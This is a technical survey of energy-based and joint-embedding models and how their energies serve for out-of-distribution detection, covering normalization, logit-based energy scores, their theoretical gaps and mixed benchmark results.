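# Uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection in energy-based and joint-embedding models

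## Energies, joint-embedding models and what a safety check needs from them

An energy-based model assigns a number, called an energy, to each input or pair of inputs. The energy is low when the input resembles the training data, or when the two inputs in a pair fit together, and high otherwise. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) are a newer type of energy-based model. A JEPA turns two pieces of data into vectors, predicts one vector from the other, and uses the prediction error as its energy.

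Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs that come from a different source than the training data, such as road signs from a country missing from the training images, or scans from a hospital with a different machine. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution. Detection matters for safety because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right size, even an unfamiliar one. Engineers who want a system to raise an alarm, hand a case to a person (abstention) or drop a planned action therefore need a separate signal that the input is unfamiliar. The energy is a natural candidate because the model already computes it and it should be high on unfamiliar inputs. But the energy is not a probability, and some uses need probabilities, such as weighing a 1-in-1,000 risk against the harm done by stopping.

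### Turning energies into probabilities

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard account. It describes a model with an observed variable x, such as the pixels of an image, and an unknown y, such as the label "truck". The energy E(x, y) measures how badly x and y fit together, and the model outputs the y with the lowest energy. Other models score a whole input without a label, and their energy is written E(x).

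Nothing so far involves probability. The usual way to get there is the Gibbs formula, borrowed from statistical physics:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible input (an integral, if the inputs are continuous). The exponential makes every value positive and gives more weight to lower energies, and dividing by Z makes the results add up to 1. The formula for labels is the same, except that Z is the sum over the labels for one fixed image.

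Take three labels with energies 1, 2 and 4. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to a Z of about 0.522, and the probabilities come out at about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. With ten labels the work is ten exponentials and nine additions. An ordinary classifier does this every time it reports a confidence: its raw outputs, the logits, act as negative energies. (Minus the logarithm of that same sum is the "energy score" of the image as a whole, a popular alarm for unfamiliar inputs.)

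The sum Z is impractical to compute for images. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible pictures, and computing Z requires the energy of every one. LeCun and colleagues describe five levels of difficulty. Z is trivial to compute for a few labels. It has an exact formula for some simple energies, such as quadratic ones, where it is a Gaussian integral. In models with a chain or tree structure, like those of classical speech recognition, the sum has exponentially many terms but can be split into manageable pieces. At the fourth level, approximations work reasonably well. At the fifth, they do not, and one can only sample. An energy that a deep network computes over all images is generally among the hardest cases.

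There are also energies for which Z does not exist. If the model passes y through a bounded function before computing the energy, the energy has an upper bound. exp(−E) then never falls below some positive value, so its integral over an unbounded range of y is infinite. This problem does not arise for digital images, because pixel values are bounded, but it can arise for any joint-embedding model whose targets are unbounded.

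### Shifting and rescaling

We can compare two inputs without knowing Z, because Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. If their energies are 2 and 5, the Gibbs formula makes the first more probable by a factor of exp(5 − 2), about 20. Adding 100 to both energies leaves the difference at 3 and the odds at 20, so an additive constant carries no information. Tripling both energies, to 6 and 15, keeps the order but raises the odds to exp(9), about 8,100.

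The formula in the tutorial multiplies every energy by a positive constant β, which LeCun and colleagues describe as arbitrary. Tripling the energies is the same as raising β from 1 to 3. In the example with three labels, this raises the probability of the best label from 0.71 to 0.95 without changing which label is best.

Only training can tie the scale to real frequencies. Maximum likelihood training penalizes a model for odds that are too extreme or too close to even. Many energy-based models are instead trained with a loss that only requires the right answer to have a lower energy, by some margin, than the lowest-energy wrong answer. According to the tutorial, energy differences cannot serve as likelihood ratios after such training, so the 20 and the 8,100 would both be meaningless.

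A fixed cut-off can also stop working when the energies shift. An alarm that goes off above an energy of 4 separates inputs with energies of 2 and 5. If 100 is added to both energies, the alarm goes off for both inputs, although their relative odds are unchanged. Anyone who retrains or rescales a model therefore has to set the cut-off again.

### Why leave energies unnormalized?

LeCun and colleagues make a practical argument against converting energies to probabilities. A robot that must choose between steering left, steering right and going straight only needs the correct choice to have the lowest energy, and it doesn't matter how much higher the others are. Calculating probabilities would take a great deal of computation, limit the designer to energies for which Z exists, and add nothing to the decision. In their slides from the same year, they attribute the computational difficulty to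 "too many bad answers", all of which a probabilistic model has to push to low probability.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) treats the energy as the fundamental object, without assuming that it represents the logarithm of a probability. Many other researchers use "energy-based model" to mean a probabilistic model with the Gibbs formula built in, so the term has two meanings. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) still gives the intractability of probabilistic models in high-dimensional continuous domains as one reason to prefer JEPAs.

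The tutorial's most important warning for safety is that energies are "uncalibrated (i.e. measured in arbitrary units)", so two separately trained models may have scales with nothing in common. According to the tutorial, the only consistent remedy is to turn the energies into a normalized distribution. How good the resulting estimates are still depends on how well training shaped the energies. The tutorial says a distribution is needed when a model's output goes to a person or to a separately built system. A safety monitor is often such a system, so the argument from the steering robot does not apply to it without further work.

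### How a JEPA produces its energy

A JEPA has two encoders and a predictor. One encoder turns the observed data x into an embedding s_x, which is a vector of numbers, and the other turns the target y into an embedding s_y. In video, x may be the frames so far and y the next frame. The predictor takes s_x and computes a guess at s_y. The energy is the distance between this guess and s_y. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared distance in its formulas for images and video. If the predictor also receives an action, the JEPA is a latent world model, which predicts how the embedding will change when an agent acts.

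This energy scores a pair, so a world model can predict the next embedding in advance but can't compute its prediction error until the next frame arrives. When a planner compares action sequences before acting, it uses a different score, which in the library is the summed distance between the predicted embeddings and the goal embedding. A low value means that the model predicts success, but it doesn't indicate whether the model's predictions are reliable.

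Predicting embeddings is attractive because the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict. LeCun gives the example of a car approaching a fork, where the embeddings may keep the car's position and speed but leave out the trees by the road and the texture of the sidewalk. All versions of y that map to the same embedding get the same energy. This helps prediction but limits the energy's use as an alarm, because the energy cannot respond to anything the encoder has discarded. An encoder that discards texture could also discard a sheet of ice.

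The characteristic failure of these models is collapse. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains that the easiest way to make guess and target agree is to give every input the same vector. The training loss then goes to zero and the embeddings are useless. In a milder form of collapse, the embeddings vary, but only along a few dimensions. An alarm built on a fully collapsed model would never go off, because every pair has an energy of zero. A developer who looked only at the prediction loss would think the model was excellent.

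Designers have two main ways to keep the energy from being low everywhere. One is contrastive training, which raises the energy of mismatched pairs, but LeCun objects that the number of mismatched examples may have to grow exponentially with the dimension of the space. The other, which he prefers, is to add regularizers, extra terms in the loss that keep the embeddings informative. VICReg, a common regularizer, penalizes any coordinate of the embedding whose standard deviation over a batch of training examples drops below a target, typically 1. It also penalizes correlations between coordinates, so that they do not all carry the same information.

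Terver and colleagues tested how much these terms matter in a small navigation task, in which an agent has to get from one room to another. Their best model reached the goal in 97% of trials. When they removed a term that makes the model recover the action from two successive embeddings, success fell to 1%, which they attributed to collapse through spurious correlations. Removing either the variance or the covariance term lowered success by about 50 percentage points. On a set of small photographs with ten classes, one bad choice of weights for VICReg's loss terms left a classifier built on the embeddings at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing.

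Those failures occur on familiar data and are easy to notice because task performance falls with them. The regularizers also don't constrain where unfamiliar inputs land, and testing performance on familiar data would not reveal this. VICReg, for example, computes its statistics over batches of training data, so it keeps familiar inputs apart from one another, but an unfamiliar input may well land among them.

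Companies are now building on both ideas. LeCun left Meta to start AMI, which develops world models and has reportedly raised $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Logical Intelligence sells an energy-based model called Kona. In TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company's strategy chief promises "deterministic and repeatable results" for critical systems. Even if that claim holds, a model with badly shaped energies would repeat the same wrong answer.

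*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a JEPA for control, tested in simulation and on physical robots, that raises success on long planning tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%. More than half of those attempts still fail, so a warning beforehand would be useful.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can go wrong because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). More data of the same kind does not reduce the aleatoric part. LeCun lists seven sources of uncertainty. He classes three as aleatoric: the world may be random, chaotic, or only partly observable. The other four are epistemic: the sensors may deliver partial information, the embeddings may leave out something the prediction needs, the model may be too limited to represent the world accurately, or it may have had too little training data. The border is debatable, since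 partial observability and partial sensor information are similar. OOD detection is mainly meant to catch the last source, too little training data.

A plain prediction error mixes the two kinds. In the example of the car at the fork, suppose the embedding is a single number, −1 if the car goes left and +1 if it goes right, and each happens half of the time. A predictor trained with squared error to give one answer will learn to predict the average, 0. Both normal outcomes then have an energy of 1, while an outcome with embedding 0, perhaps the car driving into the barrier between the branches, has an energy of 0 and looks the most ordinary. A real encoder need not place a crash at 0, and may learn embeddings that avoid the problem, but squared error alone does not prevent it.

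LeCun's remedy is to give the predictor an extra input z, a latent variable that represents what x leaves undetermined. The predictor outputs −1 when z = 0 and +1 when z = 1, and the model tries both and keeps the lower error. Left and right then each have an energy of 0, and the barrier has an energy of 1. The latent variable accounts for the aleatoric uncertainty, so the remaining error is a better sign of something new. But z has to carry little information. If it could take any value, the predictor could match every outcome and the energy would be flat again, which is another form of collapse. The energy that Terver and colleagues define takes the action as an input but has no such latent variable, so in a random environment its errors will mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

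### How researchers measure a score

Two measures dominate the OOD literature. The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The FPR95 starts from a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs and reports what share of the OOD inputs slips through, so lower is better. ("FPR" is short for false positive rate; a positive here is an input that the check accepts as familiar.)

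A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss a whole group of OOD inputs. Suppose 90% of the OOD inputs have higher energies than any familiar input, while the other 10% have the same energy distribution as the familiar ones. The AUROC is 0.95, but the energy can't distinguish that 10% from familiar inputs.

Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a camera records 10,000 frames, of which 100 are OOD, and the check has an FPR95 of 20%. It catches 80 of the 100 OOD frames but also rejects 5% of the 9,900 ordinary frames. That makes 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven is for an OOD frame. Whether an operator can accept that rate depends on the consequences of an alarm, which the FPR95 does not measure.

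A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.71, for example, about 71% should turn out that way. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so they stay the same when all the energies are shifted or tripled. Tripling the energies does change calibration. The model that gave its best label 0.71 and the tripled version that gives it 0.95 are right equally often, so at least one of them is miscalibrated. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence that a model is calibrated.

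### Four things a check may need

Ranking inputs is the least demanding use of energies. A hospital whose radiologists can re-read 50 of 10,000 scans can send them the 50 with the highest energies. This depends only on the order of the energies, not on Z or their scale, so AUROC is a sensible measure of success.

An automatic alarm needs a threshold with a known error rate. Engineers can set one by computing energies for familiar data held out of training and choosing the value below which 95% of those energies fall. About 5% of future familiar inputs will then trigger the alarm. Conformal methods turn this recipe into a guarantee on the false alarm rate for any score, normalized or not. The guarantee does not cover how many strange inputs the alarm misses, and estimating that requires a sample of strange inputs.

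Some decisions require weighing the probability of an outcome against its harm. Suppose a robot's model gives the outcome "safe" an energy of 2 and "collision" an energy of 5, and a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping. The Gibbs formula puts the probability of a collision at about 0.047, so the expected harm of going on is about 47 times that of stopping, and the robot should stop. If the energies are tripled, the probability falls to about 0.00012 and the expected harm of going on is about an eighth of that of stopping, so the robot should go on. Both sets of energies rank the outcomes the same way, so only calibrated probabilities can determine which decision is right, and margin training does not produce energies that provide them.

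The hardest requirement is validity on inputs that nobody foresaw. Held-out data can support the other three, because one can check a ranking, a threshold or a probability against examples, but only if future inputs come from the same source. LeCun and colleagues rely on the same condition when they invoke statistical learning theory to claim that performance on training data carries over to new data. An OOD input by definition breaks this condition.

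They also observe that it does no harm for a model to give low energies to wrong answers in remote regions that its search procedure never reaches, because the search will never return those answers. This reasoning is sound for a model that chooses its own answer. But an alarm's inputs come from the world, and one of them may lie in such a region, where training never raised the energy.

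## Energy scores computed from a classifier's outputs

An engineer can compute an energy score from an ordinary image classifier's outputs, and so add out-of-distribution detection to a finished model without retraining it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the version that researchers still use as a baseline for later detectors. This score often detects unfamiliar inputs better than the classifier's own confidence does, but its theoretical justification has a gap, and recent results on realistic images are mixed.

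### From logits to one number

Suppose a classifier with K classes gives an image x the logits f_1(x) to f_K(x). Minus each logit is the energy of the image paired with that label, and Liu and colleagues combine the K values into one energy for the whole image:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" recommends setting the temperature T, a positive constant, to 1, which leaves nothing to tune. Raising T above 1 made detection worse in its tests. At T = 1, logits of 10, 2 and 1 have exponentials of about 22,026, 7 and 3, and the energy is the negative natural logarithm of their sum, about −10.0005.

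An older detection method uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. (Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results.) A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. However, networks can assign extremely high probabilities to classes for images far from their training data, so this method can miss them.

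The two scores are closely related. If f_max is the highest logit, the maximum softmax probability p_max is exp(f_max) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Taking logarithms gives

log p_max = f_max + E(x)

Familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the softmax score a worse detector. In their example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, gave nearly the same confidence to a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the formula above, the top logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so nearly all of the difference in energy came from the top logit.

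The other logits affect the energy more when the classifier is unsure. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) splits minus the energy into the top logit and a non-negative remainder, which equals −log p_max at T = 1. For a given top logit, an image therefore gets a lower energy when the classifier is less sure. Logits of 10, 10 and 10 favor none of the three labels, yet they give an energy of −11.10, which suggests a more familiar image than the −10.00 of the confident case. With K classes, the remainder can reach log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

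*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference between the energy and softmax scores as one of sign. High values among the logits other than the largest make an image appear more familiar under the energy score and less familiar under the softmax score. They don't affect a third common score, which uses only the largest logit. The mathematics doesn't determine which sign is right for a given model.

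### The test of 2020

Liu and colleagues tested how well energy scores from a CIFAR-10 classifier separate CIFAR-10 test images from those in six other datasets (one of textures, one of house numbers and four of scenes). They measured FPR95, the percentage of images from the other datasets that are mistaken for CIFAR-10 images when the threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. Replacing the softmax score with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% without retraining the classifier.

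The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, so the energy score helped a great deal at the single threshold used for FPR95 but much less over the whole ranking. The gains also varied by dataset. On one set of scenes, the FPR95 fell from 30.80% to 8.26%, while on textures it fell only from 59.28% to 52.79% and the AUROC worsened from 0.885 to 0.852. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, which is still too high for a reliable detector.

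### Fine-tuning with two margins

Liu and colleagues also trained the energy directly. They continued training the classifier on its usual data together with auxiliary outliers, unlabeled web images from which they had removed everything that appears in CIFAR. To the usual classification loss they added, with a weight of 0.1, the averages of two penalties:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

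The first term penalizes a familiar image only when its energy is above the margin m_in, and the second penalizes an outlier only when its energy is below m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a familiar image at −11.19 receives a penalty of 11.81², or about 139, and an outlier at −7.11 receives a penalty of 2.11², or about 4.5.

The main text of the paper gives a range of −3 to −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. With those values, the loss would not penalize any image with an energy between −15 and −7, whether familiar or not, so it would not separate the two kinds within that range. The main text has almost certainly swapped the two ranges, because Appendix B gives the best values for CIFAR-10 as −23 for m_in and −5 for m_out. The appendix is therefore the better source for these settings.

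On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned model reached an average FPR95 of 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for Outlier Exposure, a method that uses the same outliers but trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them. Classification error stayed at about 5%. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned model reached 47.55% and Outlier Exposure 58.10%, so even after training with outliers, the energy score missed nearly half of the unfamiliar images. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run.

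### An offset that training leaves free

Liu and colleagues conclude from the Gibbs formula that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs", meaning that lower energy indicates a region where training data are more common. As *FEVER-OOD* (2024) points out, an actual density would also require the partition function, but a detector that only ranks images can do without it. The serious problem is that training a classifier does not tie the energy E(x) to the input density p(x).

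Suppose a classifier gives one image the logits (10, 2, 1) and another the logits (4, −4, −5), which are the first set with 6 subtracted from each. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get the same class probabilities, with 0.9995 for the top class. If that class is correct for both, the training loss is also the same. But the energies are −10.00 and −4.00, so a detector that rejects images with energy above −7 would accept the first image and reject the second.

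For an image x with the correct label y, the classification loss at T = 1 is E(x, y) − E(x). Adding any number c(x) to all the logits of the image lowers both energies by c(x), so the loss, the predicted probabilities and the accuracy stay the same. Since c(x) can vary from image to image, it can produce any ranking of the images by energy. Choosing c(x) = E(x) gives every image an energy of zero. Choosing c(x) = 2E(x) reverses the sign of every energy, so an AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.08.

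Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had already noted this "extra degree of freedom" in the logits and used it by adding a training term that makes E(x) model the data. Liu and colleagues dropped that term because it is difficult to optimize, but still interpreted the energy in terms of density. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) states as a theorem that multiplying the model's joint probabilities by any positive function φ(x) preserves the class probabilities but makes the energy reflect p(x)φ(x) instead of p(x).

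Liu and colleagues observe that training pushes down the energy of the correct label, which usually dominates the sum in the score. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first label is correct, one gradient step of size 1 applied directly to the logits changes them to about 2.33, 0.76 and −0.09, and the energy falls from −2.41 to −2.59. Training on familiar images therefore tends to lower their energies as a side effect. Unfamiliar images pass through the same weights but get no such steps of their own, so some separation is plausible, though no theorem guarantees it.

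Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also restricts the offset. The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit from the embedding with a separate weight vector. Adding the same vector to all K weight vectors shifts all of an image's logits by the same offset, which varies with the image. Among these shifts, the penalty is smallest when the K vectors sum to zero. Ignoring constant bias terms, the logits of every image then average zero, and the energy equals the average log class probability. This gives the energy a definite value, but only because weight decay penalizes large weights, and the energy still has no necessary connection to density.

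### Constraining, centering and selecting logits

The fine-tuning loss with two margins includes the energy directly, so shifting the energy can increase the loss. This removes much of the freedom to shift it, but only for the familiar images and auxiliary outliers used in training. Fine-tuning trains the energy to separate these two sets, and how well it works on new inputs depends on how closely they resemble one set or the other.

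*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces NODESAFE, which constrains the logits to help detect unfamiliar items in networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. An earlier detector, GNNSafe, averages each item's energy with those of its neighbors, so one item with a large offset can distort its neighbors' scores. NODESAFE penalizes variation in the sum of the logits from item to item. Adding an offset of c to each of the K logits changes their sum by K times c, so the penalty increases when offsets vary. A second penalty, on variation in the length of the logit vector, discourages extreme energies.

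Without auxiliary outliers, NODESAFE lowered the average FPR95 across three datasets from 64.2% to 35.8% when the unfamiliar items came from an artificially altered network, and from 34.6% to 27.9% when they belonged to classes left out of training. If the logit sums became exactly equal, the energy would again be the average log probability plus a constant. The constraint therefore makes scores comparable between items but does not make them densities.

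Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, center the logits by subtracting each class's average logit over familiar images before calculating the energy. This corrects for classes whose logits are always high, but an offset that differs between images remains because they subtract the same vector from every image. If the average logits are 2, 1 and 0, the two images from the example end up with (8, 1, 1) and (2, −5, −5), and their energies are still 6 apart. Gursoy and Mansard use the centered energy as one of three signals in a combined detector and do not recommend it as a replacement for the ordinary energy.

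*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) removes the offset by using a ratio. The paper studies the laser scans that driverless cars use to find obstacles. Its network has K extra logits that stand for unfamiliar objects, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the extra logits' summed exponentials to those of the ordinary logits. Adding c to every logit multiplies both sums by exp(c), which cancels. The method also avoids having to choose margins by hand. The extra logits need training examples, however, which Li and colleagues create by raising patches of road surface into lumps. They report a false positive rate 36% lower than that of the strongest competing method. How well the method detects a real hazard depends on whether the network responds to it as it does to these artificial lumps.

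Shijo and colleagues instead select which logits to include. They sort each image's logits by size, standardize the values at each rank, and test which ranks separate training images from artificial outliers, made partly by blending pairs of photographs. Their score starts with the top logit and adds or subtracts the logits at the useful ranks, depending on the model. Over six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they report an average FPR95 6.73% below that of the top logit alone. An offset cancels in this score only if enough of the selected logits happen to be subtracted. The method finds what works for a particular model but does not solve the theoretical problem.

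### Results on ImageNet

Gursoy and Mansard used OpenOOD, a common framework for comparing detectors, to test four ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). They measured how well each score separated ImageNet photographs from images outside ImageNet's thousand classes. Two of the out-of-distribution datasets are similar to ImageNet, and three, which include textures and photographs of wildlife, are less similar. The AUROCs weight the two groups equally.

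| Classifier | Maximum softmax probability | Top logit alone | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.827 |
| RegNet | 0.871 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.707 |
| Swin-T | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.773 |

The energy score performs better than the softmax score on the convolutional networks but worse on the transformers. Its average AUROC over the four networks is 0.807, compared with 0.823 for the softmax score. On ViT-B/16, an energy threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images also rejects, on average, 89% of the ordinary ones. The energy score performs even worse on images deliberately altered to mislead the classifier, with average AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.70.

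In the results of Shijo and colleagues, the best score differs even between two convolutional networks. On ResNet-50d, a variant of ResNet-50, the energy had the highest FPR95 of the three scores, 86% against 78% for softmax, but on MobileNetV3 it had the lowest, 64% against 75%. An engineer therefore can't choose a score from the type of network alone and has to test the scores on the actual model. The best detectors in Gursoy and Mansard's comparison also differ between classifiers. The detector with the highest average, CADRef at 0.871, uses the embeddings of training images as well as the logits.

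### Apple leaves, tissue and skin

Whether a score has failed depends on what it was supposed to detect. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, describe an input that belongs to a known class but comes from a new source. A detector of new classes should accept it, but a detector of new sources should reject it. Three studies from 2026 tested the energy score on specialized images, but what the score was supposed to detect was not the same in all three.

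In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class, with a balanced accuracy of 93%. Shah then tested whether the classifier's energy score could distinguish leaves from images of other things. Its AUROC was 0.516 for cars, 0.777 for textures and 0.404 for flowers, and the softmax score gave similar results, at 0.482, 0.775 and 0.415. The energy score was therefore close to chance at separating cars from leaves, and it tended to rank flowers as more familiar than leaves.

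*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) offers a possible explanation in a proof about models trained on a single kind of image. The energy can change by no more than the length of the change in the logit vector. If an unfamiliar image differs from familiar ones only in features that the last layer ignores, the logits and the energy hardly change. Features that identify a car are of little use for separating five kinds of apple leaf, so a classifier trained only for that task may largely ignore them.

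Shah then fine-tuned the model with the two-margin loss, using 1,600 general photographs as outliers. He set each margin at the median energy of the corresponding images under the original model, since margins from CIFAR would not fit its energy scale. The AUROCs rose to 0.938 for cars, 0.942 for textures and 0.952 for flowers, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Shah ranks this method best. However, a simpler classifier with a sixth class for "none of these", trained on the same 1,600 outliers, had AUROCs of at least 0.999 and slightly higher accuracy. Shah treats it as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it had labeled outliers, but training with the energy loss also requires knowing which images are outliers. These results suggest that training on outliers contributed more to the improvement than using energy did.

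The tissue study was a harder test, with unfamiliar images of the same general kind as the familiar ones. Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, trained a linear classifier on embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, to recognize five types of tissue under the microscope. They then used the energy score to detect three types that were not in the classifier's training data (debris, lymphocytes and mucus). On the main set of colorectal images the AUROC was 0.436, which means the score tended to rate the new tissue types as more familiar than the known ones. The AUROC was 0.677 on colorectal images from other scanners and hospitals, and 0.514 on stomach tissue. With the same encoder and a classifier for everyday photographs, it had been between 0.985 and 0.992.

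A score based on distances between embeddings did better on the main tissue set (0.796), but no detector was best in every setting. Wisell and Sekeh therefore test every detector on a small labeled sample from the new setting and switch off those that do no better than chance. As few as fifty labeled images were enough to identify the reversed detectors. However, half of the images in such a sample are unfamiliar ones, so the method assumes that the user already has examples of what the detectors should flag.

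The lowest result for skin images comes from *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026), which tested whether energy scores could distinguish skin-lesion images in the ISIC archive, on which the classifier learned its labels, from smartphone photographs in PAD-UFES. The task did not involve detecting unknown diseases. The average AUROC over 13 trained models was 0.447, slightly worse than chance. However, training had explicitly pushed the encoder to represent the two sources similarly, a common technique for getting a classifier to work in more than one clinic. Tran warns against applying the result to other kinds of shift, and did not test energy scores on a conventionally trained model for comparison.

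Seven other scores that Tran computed from the same embeddings also had average AUROCs below 0.5. But separate classifiers trained to predict each image's source from those embeddings had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81. The encoder had therefore kept some of the difference between the two sources, but the energy did not reflect it.

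## Models trained to give every input an energy

A classifier's loss does not determine the energy of a whole image, so the scores in the previous section depend on a side effect of training. The alternative is to train the energy directly to be low on the training data and high elsewhere. This training is slow and often unstable, and the resulting energies detect some kinds of unfamiliar input far better than others.

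### One training step without the partition function

By the Gibbs formula, the log-probability of a training input x is −E(x) − log Z. Maximum likelihood training changes the network's weights to increase it. Nobody can compute Z for images, but training only needs the rate at which log Z changes with each weight θ. This equals minus the average of ∂E/∂θ over inputs drawn from the model's own distribution. Each weight therefore changes in proportion to

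(average of ∂E/∂θ over the model's samples) − (average of ∂E/∂θ over the training data)

The first term raises the energy of the samples and the second lowers the energy of the data. Once the samples have the same distribution as the data, the two terms cancel on average and learning stops.

A simple model of single numbers has the energy E(x) = ax²/2, where a is the only weight. The Gibbs formula turns this energy into a bell curve with variance 1/a, and ∂E/∂a is x²/2. If the data have mean 0 and variance 1 and a starts at 0.5, the model's samples have variance 2, so x²/2 averages 1 over the samples and 0.5 over the data. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first update raises a by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, to 0.6, and the curve narrows. The updates continue until a reaches 1, and none of them requires computing Z.

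The samples usually come from Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an input a little way downhill in energy and adds random noise:

x_new = x − (α/2) ∂E/∂x + noise with variance α

With a = 0.5 and α = 0.2, a chain at x = 3 moves to 2.85 and then receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45. For an image, the same step changes every pixel at once.

One update in the method of Grathwohl and colleagues goes as follows:

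1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Take starting points for the chains from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, replacing 5% of them with pure noise.
3. Run 20 Langevin steps from each starting point, with the weights fixed.
4. Change the weights to lower the average energy of the training images and raise that of the new samples.
5. Put the new samples into the buffer.

This is contrastive divergence with persistent chains ("persistent" because each chain resumes where an earlier one stopped).

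Score matching needs no samples from the model. Elflein (2021) explains in the master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* that Z is the same for every input and so does not affect the slope of the log-probability with respect to x. Score matching fits this slope to that of the data distribution. The data's true slope is unknown, but integration by parts turns the objective into one that requires only training examples. In one dimension, the objective is the average of E′(x)²/2 − E″(x) over the data, which is small when the training points lie at the bottom of energy valleys. In the bell-curve example, it equals a²/2 − a, which is lowest at the correct value, a = 1. For images, sliced score matching saves computation by measuring curvature only along random directions. The loss depends on the energy only around training inputs, so it never directly raises the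 energy of distant inputs.

### Short chains and sudden divergence

Langevin dynamics samples correctly only in the limit of infinitely many, ever smaller steps. Real chains stop early, which can cause the model to learn the wrong energy. Suppose the chains in the bell-curve example return samples with variance 1 while a is still 0.5. The averages then agree and learning stops. The samples would look correct, but the energy would describe a distribution with twice the variance of the data.

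The noise is also much weaker than the theory requires. For the step size that Grathwohl and colleagues used, α = 2, the formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the pixel values themselves, since those lie between −1 and 1. They used 0.01. Chains with so little noise mostly move toward lower energy, and their samples are more concentrated than the Gibbs formula implies. Energy differences after such training are therefore not reliable log-odds, even though the training method is derived from maximum likelihood.

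Each Langevin step takes about as much computation as one training iteration of an ordinary classifier. Grathwohl and colleagues found that chains started from scratch needed at least 80 steps, and that even those models eventually diverged. The buffer cut this to 20 steps but made training less stable. With the buffer, samples from young chains almost always showed frogs and samples from old chains almost always showed cars, so the energy partly reflected the sampling procedure.

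Training often began to diverge when one sample had a higher energy than random noise. That sample's gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others and ruined the weights. Clipping the gradients or energies either failed to stabilize training or harmed the results, so the team mostly restarted from a saved checkpoint with a new random seed. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) found that training with 20 steps consistently diverged, so they used 100. The likelihood can't be computed, so there is also no simple measure of whether a model is learning.

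### A classifier trained as an energy model

The joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues is a classifier whose energy score is itself trained. Its loss is the usual classification loss plus the contrastive term for this energy. Adding the same constant to all the logits of a training image therefore changes the total loss, though it leaves the classification loss unchanged.

JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The same kind of network trained as a plain classifier reached about 93.6%, or 95.8% with batch normalization, a standard component that the team had removed. Training JEM took about 36 hours on one GPU.

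JEM's clearest gain was in calibration. Grathwohl and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into 20 bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. On CIFAR-100, the plain classifier was 74.2% accurate but highly overconfident, while JEM was 72.2% accurate and almost perfectly calibrated. JEM did not need the extra held-out data that recalibrating a trained classifier requires.

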